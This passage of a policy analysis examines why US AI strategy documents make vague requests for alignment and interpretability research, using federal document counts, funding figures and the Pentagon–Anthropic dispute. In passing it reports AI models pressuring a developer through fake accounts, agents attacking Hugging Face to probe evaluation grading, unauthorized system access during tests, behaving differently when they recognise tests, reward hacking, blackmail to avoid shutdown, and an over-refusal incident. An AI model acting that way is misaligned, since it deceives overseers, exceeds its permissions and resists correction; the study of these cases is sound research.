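IFP does not report a separate total for interpretability or alignment. It lists funding for interpretability research as one of five themes under evidence of risks, alongside testing and incident reporting. It also lists defense funding for explainability, robustness and security as one of five themes under basic science. Requests for interpretability funding were therefore common enough for IFP to note them in two places.

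The totals of 721 recommendations on security and 662 on talent are much too broad to show that weight security or federal talent received more recommendations than interpretability. Security includes using AI to find flaws in power grids and other infrastructure, and research on protecting weights is only part of one theme. Talent includes immigration, school curricula and retraining, and only one of its five themes concerns the federal workforce. A fair comparison would require going back to the 4,784 recommendations and counting those on interpretability, weight security and the federal workforce separately.

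IFP also recorded which part of government each recommendation addressed. Of the recommendations that named one, about 12 percent were addressed to the Commerce Department, 7 percent to NSF and 6 percent to the Defense Department. IFP does not break these figures down by topic, so it is unclear whether people who asked for interpretability research were less likely to name an agency.

### Federal documents in AGORA

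AGORA allows a count of what the government itself has written. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* covers 684 federal documents from January 2020 to January 2026, and records both how many mention a risk and how many of those describe specific measures in detail:

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with detailed measures | Detailed share |
|---|---|---|---|
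| Security flaws in AI systems and attacks on them | 332 | 73 | 22% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 | 71 | 27% |
| Lack of transparency or interpretability | 163 | 72 | 44% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human goals | 38 | 10 | 26% |

Security comes up twice as often as interpretability. But federal authors are twice as likely to go into detail when they mention interpretability, so almost the same number of documents discuss each subject in detail. By this measure, the claim that interpretability gets vaguer treatment is wrong.

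Fewer than 6 percent of the documents mention misaligned goals, and only ten describe measures against them in detail. A search would support the claim that the subject is rare only if it were limited to alignment in the strict sense and left out transparency.

These figures count discussions of a risk, and a document can discuss a risk at length without requesting any research funding. A rule requiring an agency to explain its automated decisions could count toward interpretability, even though it wouldn't fund research on a model's internals. The security category also includes many flaws unrelated to stolen weights.

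Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, did the classifying. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reports that the researchers chose it after comparing five models with six human reviewers on six documents, a small test for a collection this size. MIT warns that the model tends to mark documents as covering risks that they barely address. That would inflate the number of mentions, though it is hard to say which subject's count is inflated most.

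More than half of the documents in the AGORA archive come from Congress, according to *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers* (2026), a study of computer tools for searching it. Many are bills that never passed. A single section of a long law can count as a document, so the archive gives a narrow clause on drone suppliers as much weight as a national strategy. ETO lists 37 AI sections in the 2026 defense act, while the whole Action Plan is one document.

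Security is more prominent when only enacted laws are counted. ETO's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* covers 147 documents from laws Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025, all but 36 of them from defense authorization acts. In ETO's analysis of these laws, security is the most common risk-related subject, followed by reliability and then safety. Congress often funds AI talent or research, but ETO's examples of the research are microelectronics, high-performance computing and transport technology. One law lets an agency set up testbeds to examine the conditions under which AI systems fail, which counts as testing.

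*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), which groups the words of policy documents into topics, finds one topic in national-security texts that combines standards bodies, workforce development and cybersecurity. Talent and security thus tend to appear in the same passages, which helps explain how an author can cover both without discussing research.

### Documents, recommendations and dollars

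Five of the eleven documents recommend funding alignment research, which contradicts the claim that such recommendations are rare, at least in a sample chosen partly for its relevance to the subject. Counting documents favors alignment research, however, because a commission report with one sentence on the subject in 756 pages counts as much as a report with a chapter on it.

Only two of the nearly one hundred actions in the Action Plan call for research on interpretability or control, but few concern government talent or weight security either. Three would bring AI experts into government or develop the Pentagon's own, and two would directly protect models or the data centers that run them. The talent and security counts would be higher if they included training federal employees to use chatbots, or classified computing environments. The claim that the Action Plan neglects alignment research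 in favor of protecting weights is wrong about both the number of requests and their precision.

Three other documents support the claim better, though two are short outlines in which any omission means little. In the 2026 defense act, Congress set talent and security requirements and assigned them to named officials, but did not mention alignment research. The Special Competitive Studies Project asked for rules to protect model weights, and Mahmood asked for more experts and a secure supply chain, but neither asked for alignment research.

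The documents contain too few dollar figures to rank the three subjects by priority. The only sum attached to any of the graded requests is the commission's $21.5 million a year for officials and their staff, which falls under talent. The requests on alignment and interpretability research and on weight security have none.

Research could still receive money without a sum set aside for it, however. The same commission wanted $32 billion a year for civilian AI research by 2026 and expected some of it to go to interpretability and the control of AI behavior. Just 1 percent would have given those fields $320 million, about fifteen times the amount for the officials. But agencies could also have followed the recommendation while giving those fields nothing and spending all the money on machine vision and the other areas in the plan.

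## Reasons that lie in the research itself

Requests for alignment research may be so vague because an agency can't check whether it got an aligned model the way it can check whether it got 50 AI specialists or a data center that meets one of RAND's security levels. Other possible reasons are that officials may expect companies to do the work, researchers outside those companies may lack the means to contribute, and experts disagree about which approaches are worth funding.

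### No agreed measure of alignment

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in use, so a passing score can be a misleading target. Anthropic tries to measure how often this recognition affects behavior in simulated tasks. An investigator with interpretability tools examines the model's internal states, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). A score of 6 or higher means that treating the situation as a test shaped a concrete choice. For Claude Mythos 5.2, 43 percent of transcripts scored in that range, compared with between 32 and 36 percent for three earlier models.

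Anthropic gives little indication of whether recognizing tests made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much, and cheema considers that the more serious gap. Suppose the army's resupply agent performed well in 100 simulated campaigns, but recognizing the test influenced its choices in 43 of them. Its commanders would not know how many of those 43 would have gone wrong in the field.

Even when results improve, the cause can be unclear. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Claude Mythos 5, which used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was better training or greater awareness of being tested. A contract that paid for fewer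 harmful actions in tests would pay out even if the models had only become more aware of being tested.

Companies therefore argue for safety from several kinds of evidence rather than one measurement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its case about misalignment on eight claims. One is that its models are "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has failed to notice. Anthropic supports this claim with its experience of earlier models, its work with deliberately adversarial training, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and its tests of their alignment. Each step ends in a judgment such as "somewhat unlikely". Anthropic also concedes that its models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

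METR, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) guessed that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but mainly because its models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If the risk is low because a model cannot do much harm, officials learn little about whether alignment research has worked, and the reassurance weakens as models become more capable.

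The review was lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it made no redactions. A longer investigation might have found better evidence, but METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in May on another subject, the risk that a Claude model would automate research. METR agreed that this risk was very low, but only because of evidence from outside Anthropic's report, in which Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no".

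A precise target can also do harm. For example, an agency might refuse to buy any model whose written reasoning contained plans to deceive. CNAS warns that developers would then have an incentive to train models to hide such plans. An official who knows this might reasonably prefer a vague request to a precise one that makes models harder to monitor.

The measurement problem is only a partial explanation, however. It could make a concrete task hard to write, but an agency can set a budget and a deadline for awarding grants without any measure of alignment. Of the 16 research requests scored so far, four include a concrete task, one includes a sum and none includes a deadline. Concrete tasks should be the hardest element to specify, yet they are more common than sums or deadlines. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence asked for $200 million a year for AI institutes without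 giving them a concrete task.

Researchers can also define narrow tasks whose results are easy to check. One team could plant hidden behaviors in a set of models, and an agency could pay other teams to find them by a deadline. An auditor could then count how many were found, although finding every planted behavior would not prove that a method also detects objectives that arise by accident.

Kraprayoon's memo offers some support for the explanation. It recommends guaranteed purchases and dedicated research organizations for work with well-defined technical milestones, and its example is a security project to build protected computing clusters for training large models. For more fundamental research, it recommends small, fast grants. But the Action Plan's request for new approaches to AI capabilities also scored 0, although researchers have many benchmarks for capabilities. The plan seems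 to be vague about basic research in general.

Officials may write vague requests for interpretability research because researchers have no agreed way to measure progress. This explanation could be tested if researchers agreed on a measure for even one narrow task, such as finding planted behaviors. More precise requests for that task in later strategies would support it. If officials still asked only to "advance interpretability", the vagueness would have another cause.

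### The expectation that companies will pay

Companies have good reasons to fix failures that cost them money. Kraprayoon's examples are chatbots that mistreat customers and self-driving cars that crash. Competition has not stopped all progress on alignment. According to CNAS, OpenAI and Anthropic released models that were especially prone to reward hacking, then more capable models that misbehaved less.

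AI companies also respond to incidents. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, describe the July attack on Hugging Face, which involved hundreds of OpenAI agents trying to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic have since reported slowing their reinforcement learning, the reward-based part of training, to improve safety. An official could conclude that the companies were already handling the problem.

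But the slowdown came after the attack, and commercial pressure is weakest where nobody has been harmed yet or nobody is clearly liable. Kraprayoon expects gaps in costly basic research on abilities that emerge unexpectedly, and in work on failures caused by many agents interacting, where it may be unclear whose agent was at fault. Industry insiders told Mills (*The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, 2026) that the race among companies and countries may be incompatible with safety.

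Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its computing power among making its AI more capable, making it safer and serving customers. Extra safety research therefore has to take computing power from one of the other two uses. In one simulation with an assumed 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, moving computing power from customers to safety early on reduces the chance to 51 percent. With an assumed chance of 25 percent, the same shift reduces it to 14 percent.

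These results depend on the assumed rate of progress in safety research, and in Gan's model a regulator limits how much service customers can lose. A company acting alone would have a weaker incentive to do safety research, because it would provide less service to its customers, and perhaps lose business to a rival, while everyone shared the reduction in risk. This is the usual economic argument for public funding, and it applies even to a company whose managers take the danger seriously.

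Published figures mix different kinds of spending, so they do not show how large the resulting gap is. Granted AI's *The AI Alignment Funding Boom*, a post on a commercial site for grant seekers, reports that governments, companies and international coalitions together announced more than $200 million in new alignment and safety funding in the first quarter of 2026. METR's *Updates* page reports about $71 million in commitments raised in the six months to August. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports a $36 million grant from the foundation Coefficient Giving to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack.

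| Money | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| US private investment, 2024 | $109.1 billion | All AI |
| US non-defense public research, fiscal year 2025 | about $3.3 billion | All AI |
| Announcements by governments, companies and coalitions, early 2026 | more than $200 million | Alignment and other safety research |
| Commitments to METR, six months to August 2026 | about $71 million | Mostly evaluation and investigation |
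| Coefficient Giving's grant to Redwood Research | $36 million | One organization |

At the pace of early 2026, announced funding would reach about $800 million in a year, less than 1 percent of private AI investment in 2024. This comparison is rough because announcements can cover several years of spending and may leave out most of the work companies do on their own models. Without figures for that work, nobody can calculate how much of the field's funding already comes from companies.

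Philanthropy fills part of the gap, but it also depends on the AI industry. Stan writes that a further $40 billion a year depends on two stock-market listings, one of which is presumably Anthropic's, which took place in November. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive also points to a 5 percent stock contribution to a public benefit fund, though such a fund could support many causes besides alignment.

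Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks what would happen if the leading AI companies lost 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years, and suspects that major donors' wealth is heavily tied to AI. One commenter replied that money for safety might matter less in that case. That would be true if AI progress stopped, but progress could continue even if share prices fell. Public grants would not automatically shrink with the companies' share prices.

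Weight security provides the strongest evidence against the explanation that officials expect companies to handle alignment and interpretability. A company that has spent $100 million training a model has an obvious commercial reason to protect it, yet officials still ask for government action on security. CNAS, DARPA and the Institute for Progress all discuss what companies can be expected to do about alignment or interpretability, and all use it to argue for public funding. Some officials may privately assume that companies will handle the problem, but evidence of that would have to come from interviews or early drafts.

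The incidents of 2026 also offer a way to test whether officials were relying on companies. If they were, the Hugging Face attack should have made them less confident, and later strategies should include more public research. The June presidential memorandum and the House committee's defense bill came before the attack, so neither can settle the question. The next federal research plan could, if officials explain why they chose its priorities.

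### Models, computing power and pay

A university team can have a good idea but no way to test it on the most advanced models. It may also struggle to keep its best researchers. An official who knows this might expect public grants to achieve little and leave the work to researchers at AI companies.

Anthropic's fellowship for early-career safety researchers provides $3,850 a week and about $15,000 a month in computing credits, according to Granted AI, or about $380,000 per fellow over a full year. On those terms, the $40 million a year that Kraprayoon proposes for a fellowship and small grants would support about 105 researchers. That would be a substantial program, but experienced researchers would cost more, and $15,000 a month would not be enough to train a frontier model.

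Some work also requires a company's private records. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests, and found three incidents. While preparing material for METR, the company discovered a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a second search of about 481 million transcripts, in which Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an automated scan had flagged. An outside team would have needed access to the records and enough computing power to search them.

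The episode also suggests that outsiders can contribute, since Anthropic found the missing transcripts because it was preparing to share them. In 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks stress-testing the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents. In a separate three-week exercise that year, another METR employee and a Redwood Research employee tested OpenAI's. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities, according to METR. They required the companies' cooperation, but not teams the size of the companies' research departments.

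Access does not guarantee that others can use the results. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same internal access as its own risk team, along with company hardware and a workspace, according to the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic still redacted METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), removing most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to keep out confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions, but other scientists could not check much of the evidence.

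Cotra, who works at METR, argues for publishing as much of the evidence as possible. Companies could then learn from one another's methods without exchanging secrets privately, and outside scientists could judge whether an evaluator had done good work. These scientists would also weigh safety and speed differently from company employees, because a catastrophe could harm them but they would gain much less from faster development. A public grant could require publication, but it cannot force companies outside the grant agreement to release their data.

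More computing power would let a university team repeat experiments on many open-weight models to see whether a result holds across them. If the team also had access to a frontier model's internals, it could repeat Anthropic's experiment on suppressing a model's recognition that it is being tested. To learn why training produced that recognition, it would also need training records and perhaps enough computing power to repeat part of the training. A government that supplies only computing power will therefore get useful research, but mostly on open-weight models.

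Giving more people access creates a security risk. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models, and someone later systematically probed its public systems. METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information. An outside laboratory that held a frontier model's weights would be a much more attractive target, so a serious access program would need some of the security measures already requested in the strategy documents.

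These obstacles are real, but they are a reason to make more specific requests. An official who believes that researchers need chips and frontier models can request both, as Kraprayoon did by proposing that companies contribute them to a consortium. DARPA's AI Forge also includes computing power. Officials who considered public research hopeless without such access would probably say so or reserve some computing time for alignment. The White House and the Atlantic Council instead requested computing power for researchers in general.

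An agency could test how much the obstacles matter by funding some interpretability teams with money alone and giving similar teams computing power and model access as well. If developers adopted methods mainly from the second group, money without access would be a poor investment. If the two groups did about equally well, the lack of access would be a weak reason for not funding the work.

### Disagreement about what to fund

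Experts disagree about how hard alignment is and what governments should do about it. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic writes that most current language models are "pretty well aligned", but that he remains very worried about future ones. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) set out the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's view in *The Problem*. They expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligent AI with anything like today's methods, and they want an aggressive policy response. An official who accepted Hubinger's view might fund research on problems that current models barely show, while one who agreed with Bensinger and colleagues might consider a grant program far too little.

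The same incident can lead to different requests. Safety researchers have largely treated the attack on Hugging Face as an alignment crisis, but Kapoor and Narayanan look for a middle ground between these researchers and cybersecurity specialists. People who see mainly an alignment failure will want to know why the agents attacked, while those who see mainly a security failure will want better barriers between test systems and the internet.

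Anthropic's own incidents involved both problems. The company told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but had mistakenly connected it to the real internet. Mowshowitz reports criticism of a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that the faulty setup, rather than misaligned goals, best explained the incidents. The company later retreated from the letter. A legislator who read only the letter would have had little reason to add alignment research to a bill.

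The dispute over interpretability is partly about timing. Amodei considers interpretability relevant to the danger of losing control of AI, and Anthropic already uses it to study how models recognize that they are being tested. But a skeptic who accepts the companies' projection that reliably understanding models will take five to ten years can still prefer to fund control measures that agencies could use sooner.

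Some findings would also surprise an official who tried to choose a method in advance. Models that learn to cheat for rewards can become more deceptive in unrelated tasks. CNAS describes research in which developers kept cheating from spreading into wider misbehavior by telling models during training that it was acceptable, although the obvious remedy is to tell them it is wrong. The developers could then address the cheating itself through instructions when they deployed the model.

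Disagreement among researchers is still a weak reason to withhold money. They differ over methods, but Kraprayoon points to substantial expert agreement on which research areas deserve priority. An agency can fund several approaches and expect some to fail. Kraprayoon notes that more than 10 percent of the projects in an earlier program of fast grants produced transformative results, which is a good return on small grants for uncertain ideas.

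Another objection is that alignment research can make models more capable. A method that helps a model follow complicated instructions also makes it a better product, and perhaps a more dangerous one if its objectives are wrong. Gan finds that committing a fixed share of computing power to safety before knowing how well the research will work has little downside, unless that research also advances capabilities. This would be a good reason to choose projects carefully, but it does not explain well why national-security strategies leave the research out, since the governments that write them mostly want more capable AI. Rosenblatt and Berg even presented the gain in capability as an advantage.

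The specialist papers offer a little evidence that disagreement leads to vagueness. CNAS writes that nobody knows which alignment methods will prove most promising, and its research request scores 1. Rosenblatt and Berg chose four areas of research, and their contract proposal scores 3. Two papers are too few to establish a pattern, and an opinion article may have more freedom to take sides. A better test would be to ask a larger group of strategy writers which approaches they considered promising before grading their requests. If those with firm views named agencies and sums more often, disagreement would probably be part of the cause of the vagueness.

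## Reasons that lie in institutions and politics

Some requests for alignment research may be hard to find because defense officials use other words for it. Requests may also be missing or vague because of party politics, competition with China and the need for a document's drafters to agree.

### Other words for the same work

The Pentagon's AI office, CDAO, defines alignment in its lexicon as "a measure of whether artificial intelligence models represent human preferences or values". It describes the alignment problem as a mismatch between an AI's responses and people's "moral or aesthetic preferences". An officer who relied on these definitions would probably call the resupply agent unreliable rather than misaligned, because sending small loads down safe roads while a unit runs out of fuel is not obviously a failure of morals or taste.

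CDAO lists both terms under ethics and governance, but it also lists artificial intelligence itself there, so the category means little. It also uses "alignment" inconsistently. Its entry on one prompting technique describes overcoming the alignment problem as getting answers closer to the desired format and detail, while its entry on jailbreaks treats alignment as a safeguard that an attacker gets around.

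Other entries include many of the same ideas without using the word. CDAO calls AI "governable" if it fulfills its intended functions, can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and can be switched off if it misbehaves. This definition combines parts of alignment with AI control. CDAO's definition of explainability, which is close to interpretability, requires reasons that users can understand and that reflect how the system reached its output. CDAO's *Responsible AI* gives the goal as "justified confidence", a phrase the 2021 commission used in a chapter title.

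The eleven documents compared earlier contain seven requests for research funding. The table shows how many of them a reader would find by searching for each group of words in turn.

| Search words | Further requests found | Examples of false hits |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 1 (Harris and colleagues) | Hegseth's line about "imperfect alignment" |
| Interpretability, interpretable | 4 (two in the Action Plan, one in the 2025 priorities memo, one from the 2021 commission) | "Interpretable results" in the Pentagon's Project Grant |
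| Control, controllable, steerable | 2 (NSPM-11 and the 2021 commission) | Export controls |
| Reliability, assurance, testing | 0 | The defense act's framework for assessing models |

A search for "alignment" alone would miss six of the seven. The last row adds nothing, partly because the coding rule counts research on testing and assurance as evaluation. A looser rule would include the Atlantic Council's request for research on evaluation, which would raise the number of documents that ask for research from five to six of the eleven.

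Wider searches of defense material bring in many irrelevant passages because words such as "alignment" and "reliable" are also used in other senses. In Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), Andrew Mapes of CDAO uses "prior alignment" to mean the office's former place on the organization chart. According to Nextgov's *Pentagon releases responsible AI toolkit* (2023), the toolkit improves the "alignment" of AI projects to best practices. Gairola (2026), in *Pentagon Tech Chief Emil Michael Slams Anthropic*, quotes Michael asking for a "reliable, steady partner", meaning a supplier.

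Counting every request for reliability as alignment research would also hide a difference between the two. According to CNAS, an unreliable system may correct its own mistakes, while a misaligned one may keep working toward the wrong objective and is more likely to resist correction. An imperfect logistics algorithm wastes some fuel, but a misaligned one could keep favoring the wrong roads until a whole front was short of supplies. CNAS therefore wants agencies to treat alignment as a separate but related problem. An agency with a budget for "reliability" could spend it all on ordinary errors.

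A keyword search finds few requests because the documents use other terms, such as "controllable" instead of "aligned". This difference in vocabulary doesn't explain the low scores, since the grades depend on what each passage asks for, including any sum or deadline, rather than the terms it uses.

### The AI Safety Institute's new names

On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the Biden-era US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

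Under the statement, CAISI would still "facilitate testing and collaborative research" on harnessing and securing commercial AI, but the six duties that follow are about guidelines, evaluations, coordination with other agencies and American interests abroad. The evaluations of national-security risks were to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The duties mention covert, malicious behavior only in connection with adversaries' AI. CAISI's staff could still have studied an American model that hid its objectives, but none of the six duties required it.

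Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025), in an opinion article, called the renaming a pivot from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability to innovation, speed and competitiveness. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group ARI, saw a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" with bipartisan support (quoted in MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Carson was largely right about testing. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that in May 2026 the center signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

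The new agreements include "targeted research", but its stated purposes are to assess what models can do and to improve AI security. Both are closer to testing than to alignment. Politics may have affected the center's staff more than its duties. Axios reported that Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, was pushed out as director after four days.

The second name change is much weaker evidence about priorities. It followed Trump's order of September 29, 2026 on the term "Super Intelligence", but Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* reports that the old legal definition applies to the new term for now. NIST had updated its topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017), by the day after the order. By November the center was called CAISSI, but NIST's list of its duties is almost word for word the list from June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

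The research clause therefore remained after both changes but did not become more specific. In March 2026, CNAS advised the center to add alignment, including models' capacity for strategic deception and hidden communication, to its focus areas, but the November list does not include it. The center's staff have nevertheless published on a closely related problem, AI agents that cheat on evaluations, which suggests they can study some misaligned behavior as part of their testing work.

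The Action Plan suggests that party politics had not turned the administration against this research. The White House published it seven weeks after Lutnick's announcement, gave interpretability and control their own heading, and named CAISI as a partner in the DARPA program. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan* describes many of the Plan's provisions as part of an emerging bipartisan consensus. The group saw more partisan danger in a rule limiting government purchases to "objective" language models, because officials could use vague wording to suppress valid ethical guardrails or exclude particular developers.

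Both parties have allies who are interested in advanced AI. In November 2026, Hammond wrote in *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team* that AI able to automate its own research had become "an urgent question of national readiness". His think tank, the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, renamed its AI program to match the president's new terminology.

The 2021 commission reported four years before Lutnick's complaint about censorship, yet its two research requests score 0 and 1, while the Trump administration's best scores 2. Party politics probably explains why officials now avoid the word "safety" in a center's name, but it is a poor explanation for vague requests, which were made both before and after that change. Grading President Biden's 2024 memorandum on the same scale would be a better test, because it had the same kind of audience as the Trump administration's documents.

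### Competition with China

According to the White House website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, "America is in a race for Super Intelligence" because whoever builds the largest ecosystem will set global standards and gain the economic and security benefits. If size and speed decide the race, a team that spends six months studying a model before release delays the country by that long.

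CNAS is more concerned with a race to use AI. It calls the Pentagon's urgency appropriate and notes that China's military has been trying to build language models into its command and intelligence systems. But Chinese commanders also have to decide how much access to give a model they don't understand. Research that let American commanders connect the resupply agent to the command network a year earlier would save time. CNAS also hopes that ways of proving how a model was trained would let the United States give other countries credible assurances about its AI, which could also help it in the contest over standards.

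Both arguments appear in strategy documents, so a document's emphasis on China does not predict whether it includes a request for this research. The 2021 commission's report and the Action Plan are both concerned with American leadership and together contain four of the seven requests, but the Special Competitive Studies Project and Mahmood were just as concerned with it and made none.

Competition is a better explanation for why authors treat weight security differently from alignment research. A stolen model gives China something that cost an American company hundreds of millions of dollars, so protecting weights is an obvious way to stay ahead. A misaligned model mainly harms the country that uses it, and Chinese developers face the same problem. An author who judges every proposal by how it affects the gap between the two countries will see the value of security at once, but will need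 the argument about reliability to see the value of alignment research.

The race also influences whose models the government examines. CAISI's duties include comparing American and foreign systems and looking for backdoors in adversaries' AI. It has evaluated models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai. The government can study the internals of Z.ai's model without permission because it is open-weight, but studying those of a leading American model usually requires the company's cooperation. Methods for finding hidden behavior in Chinese models would probably help with American ones, so a program justified by competition could also produce useful alignment research.

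Officials who consider reliability a military advantage may also want to keep the research secret, so they could be keeping public requests for it vague on purpose. The Pentagon's January strategy does have a classified annex. But protecting model weights is at least as sensitive, and the Action Plan still describes the attackers that secure data centers should withstand. Officials could also announce a budget and a deadline for alignment research without revealing any method.

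### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In fall 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions on the military's use of Claude. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. After talks failed, Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth designated it a supply chain risk.

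The two restrictions were contract terms. Anthropic could not enforce them through the model or see how the department was using it. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, nevertheless directed much of his criticism at Anthropic's practice of training Claude on a "constitution", a document that sets out values and principles. Gizmodo's *The Pentagon Claims That Anthropic’s ‘Soul’ Creates a Supply-Chain Risk* quotes Michael objecting to a policy preference "baked into the model through its constitution, its soul". He feared that soldiers would get "ineffective weapons" as a result, according to The Decoder's *US War Department CTO says Anthropic's AI models "pollute" the supply chain*. In Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026), he accuses the company of trying to "impose on Americans their corporate laws".

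The Pentagon's own lexicon helps explain Michael's criticism. An official who takes alignment to mean that a model represents human values will want to know whose values, and may see a company's alignment training as politics. But Michael worried that Claude might put its developer's preferences ahead of the military's, which is a worry about misalignment if alignment means that a model pursues its operators' objectives. CNAS gives an example that would alarm him, a misaligned model that inappropriately blows the whistle on its operators.

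Some officials had also encountered alignment mainly when a model refused to help. The government's lawyers repeatedly cited a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Outside the talks about restrictions, Anthropic had received only positive feedback on Claude from its government customers.

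Anthropic argued from reliability as well as values. Amodei told Michael that his proposals came from knowing the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and the company did not think Claude could conduct autonomous warfare reliably. Hegseth called these concerns "understandable" but replied that other vendors had never raised them. Anthropic also argued that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values", which made it easier for officials to treat a technical warning as a political one. Hegseth's January strategy requires contracts to allow any lawful use, under a heading that includes the words "Out with Utopian Idealism". It also calls for models "free from usage policy constraints", according to *When the court said Orwellian*, a forum post about the case.

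The court dispute was mainly about whether the government could trust Anthropic. The government feared that the company's products contained undisclosed guardrails, according to Lawfare, a legal-affairs publication. But in the California case the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and the court ruled largely for Anthropic in August 2026. Anthropic's challenge to a designation under another law went to an appeals court in Washington. At a hearing in May, two of the three judges suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the vendor were enough to justify the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

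The appeals court upheld that designation on September 25, finding "ample support" for it, with one dissent (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In late November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, still thought the court would probably agree.

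Officials could not inspect the model, so they judged the company instead. Interpretability research might one day let them check the model directly for undisclosed guardrails, much as they would check for behavior planted by an enemy. The dispute therefore gave the Pentagon a new reason to fund the research, though none of the officials quoted here publicly drew that conclusion.

The dispute doesn't seem to have turned the administration against the work either. Three months after the designation, Trump issued a memorandum in June ordering agencies to prioritize research on steerable and controllable AI. Officials may have found "steerable" easier to accept because the memorandum's definition refers to chosen objectives and not to values. The dispute also came too late to explain the Action Plan or any earlier document. It could matter more for later ones, since Michael is now one of four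 leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, which, according to Open Magazine, coordinates federal policy on advanced AI.

### Recommendations that every author can support

Suppose three people are writing a strategy for the army with the resupply agent. One expects AI progress to slow down, another worries mostly about Chinese spies, and the third expects future agents to deceive their operators. All three can support hiring people who understand AI and protecting the agent's weights. Only the third sees an urgent need for research on deceptive agents. If all three must approve the text, that research is the easiest item to cut.

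This would explain why recommendations on talent and security appear in documents with different views of the risks. But their advantage is smaller than it looks, because they also depend on a view of the future, though a more widely shared one. If progress slowed, the army could have specialists it didn't need, and CNAS proposes keeping experts on standby partly to avoid hiring too many too early. Protecting weights achieves little if the army uses an open-weight model that anyone can download.

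Support for alignment research depends less on expecting misaligned AI than the argument assumes. Of the seven requests in the eleven documents, only Harris and colleagues' rests on that expectation. The 2021 commission wanted systems that worked well enough for people to use them. The White House wanted to understand why models produce their outputs so that it could use the models in defense. The writer who expects progress to slow also has a reason to support this research, because the army would then use today's unpredictable models for longer.

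The evidence for misalignment varies in how much readers must accept to find it convincing. In an experiment that Anthropic published in 2025, leading models in a simulated company often blackmailed an executive to avoid being shut down. Critics called the setting unrealistic, and CNAS accepts that real deployments are unlikely to produce the same combination of cues. The result would be more persuasive to readers who already worried about deceptive AI.

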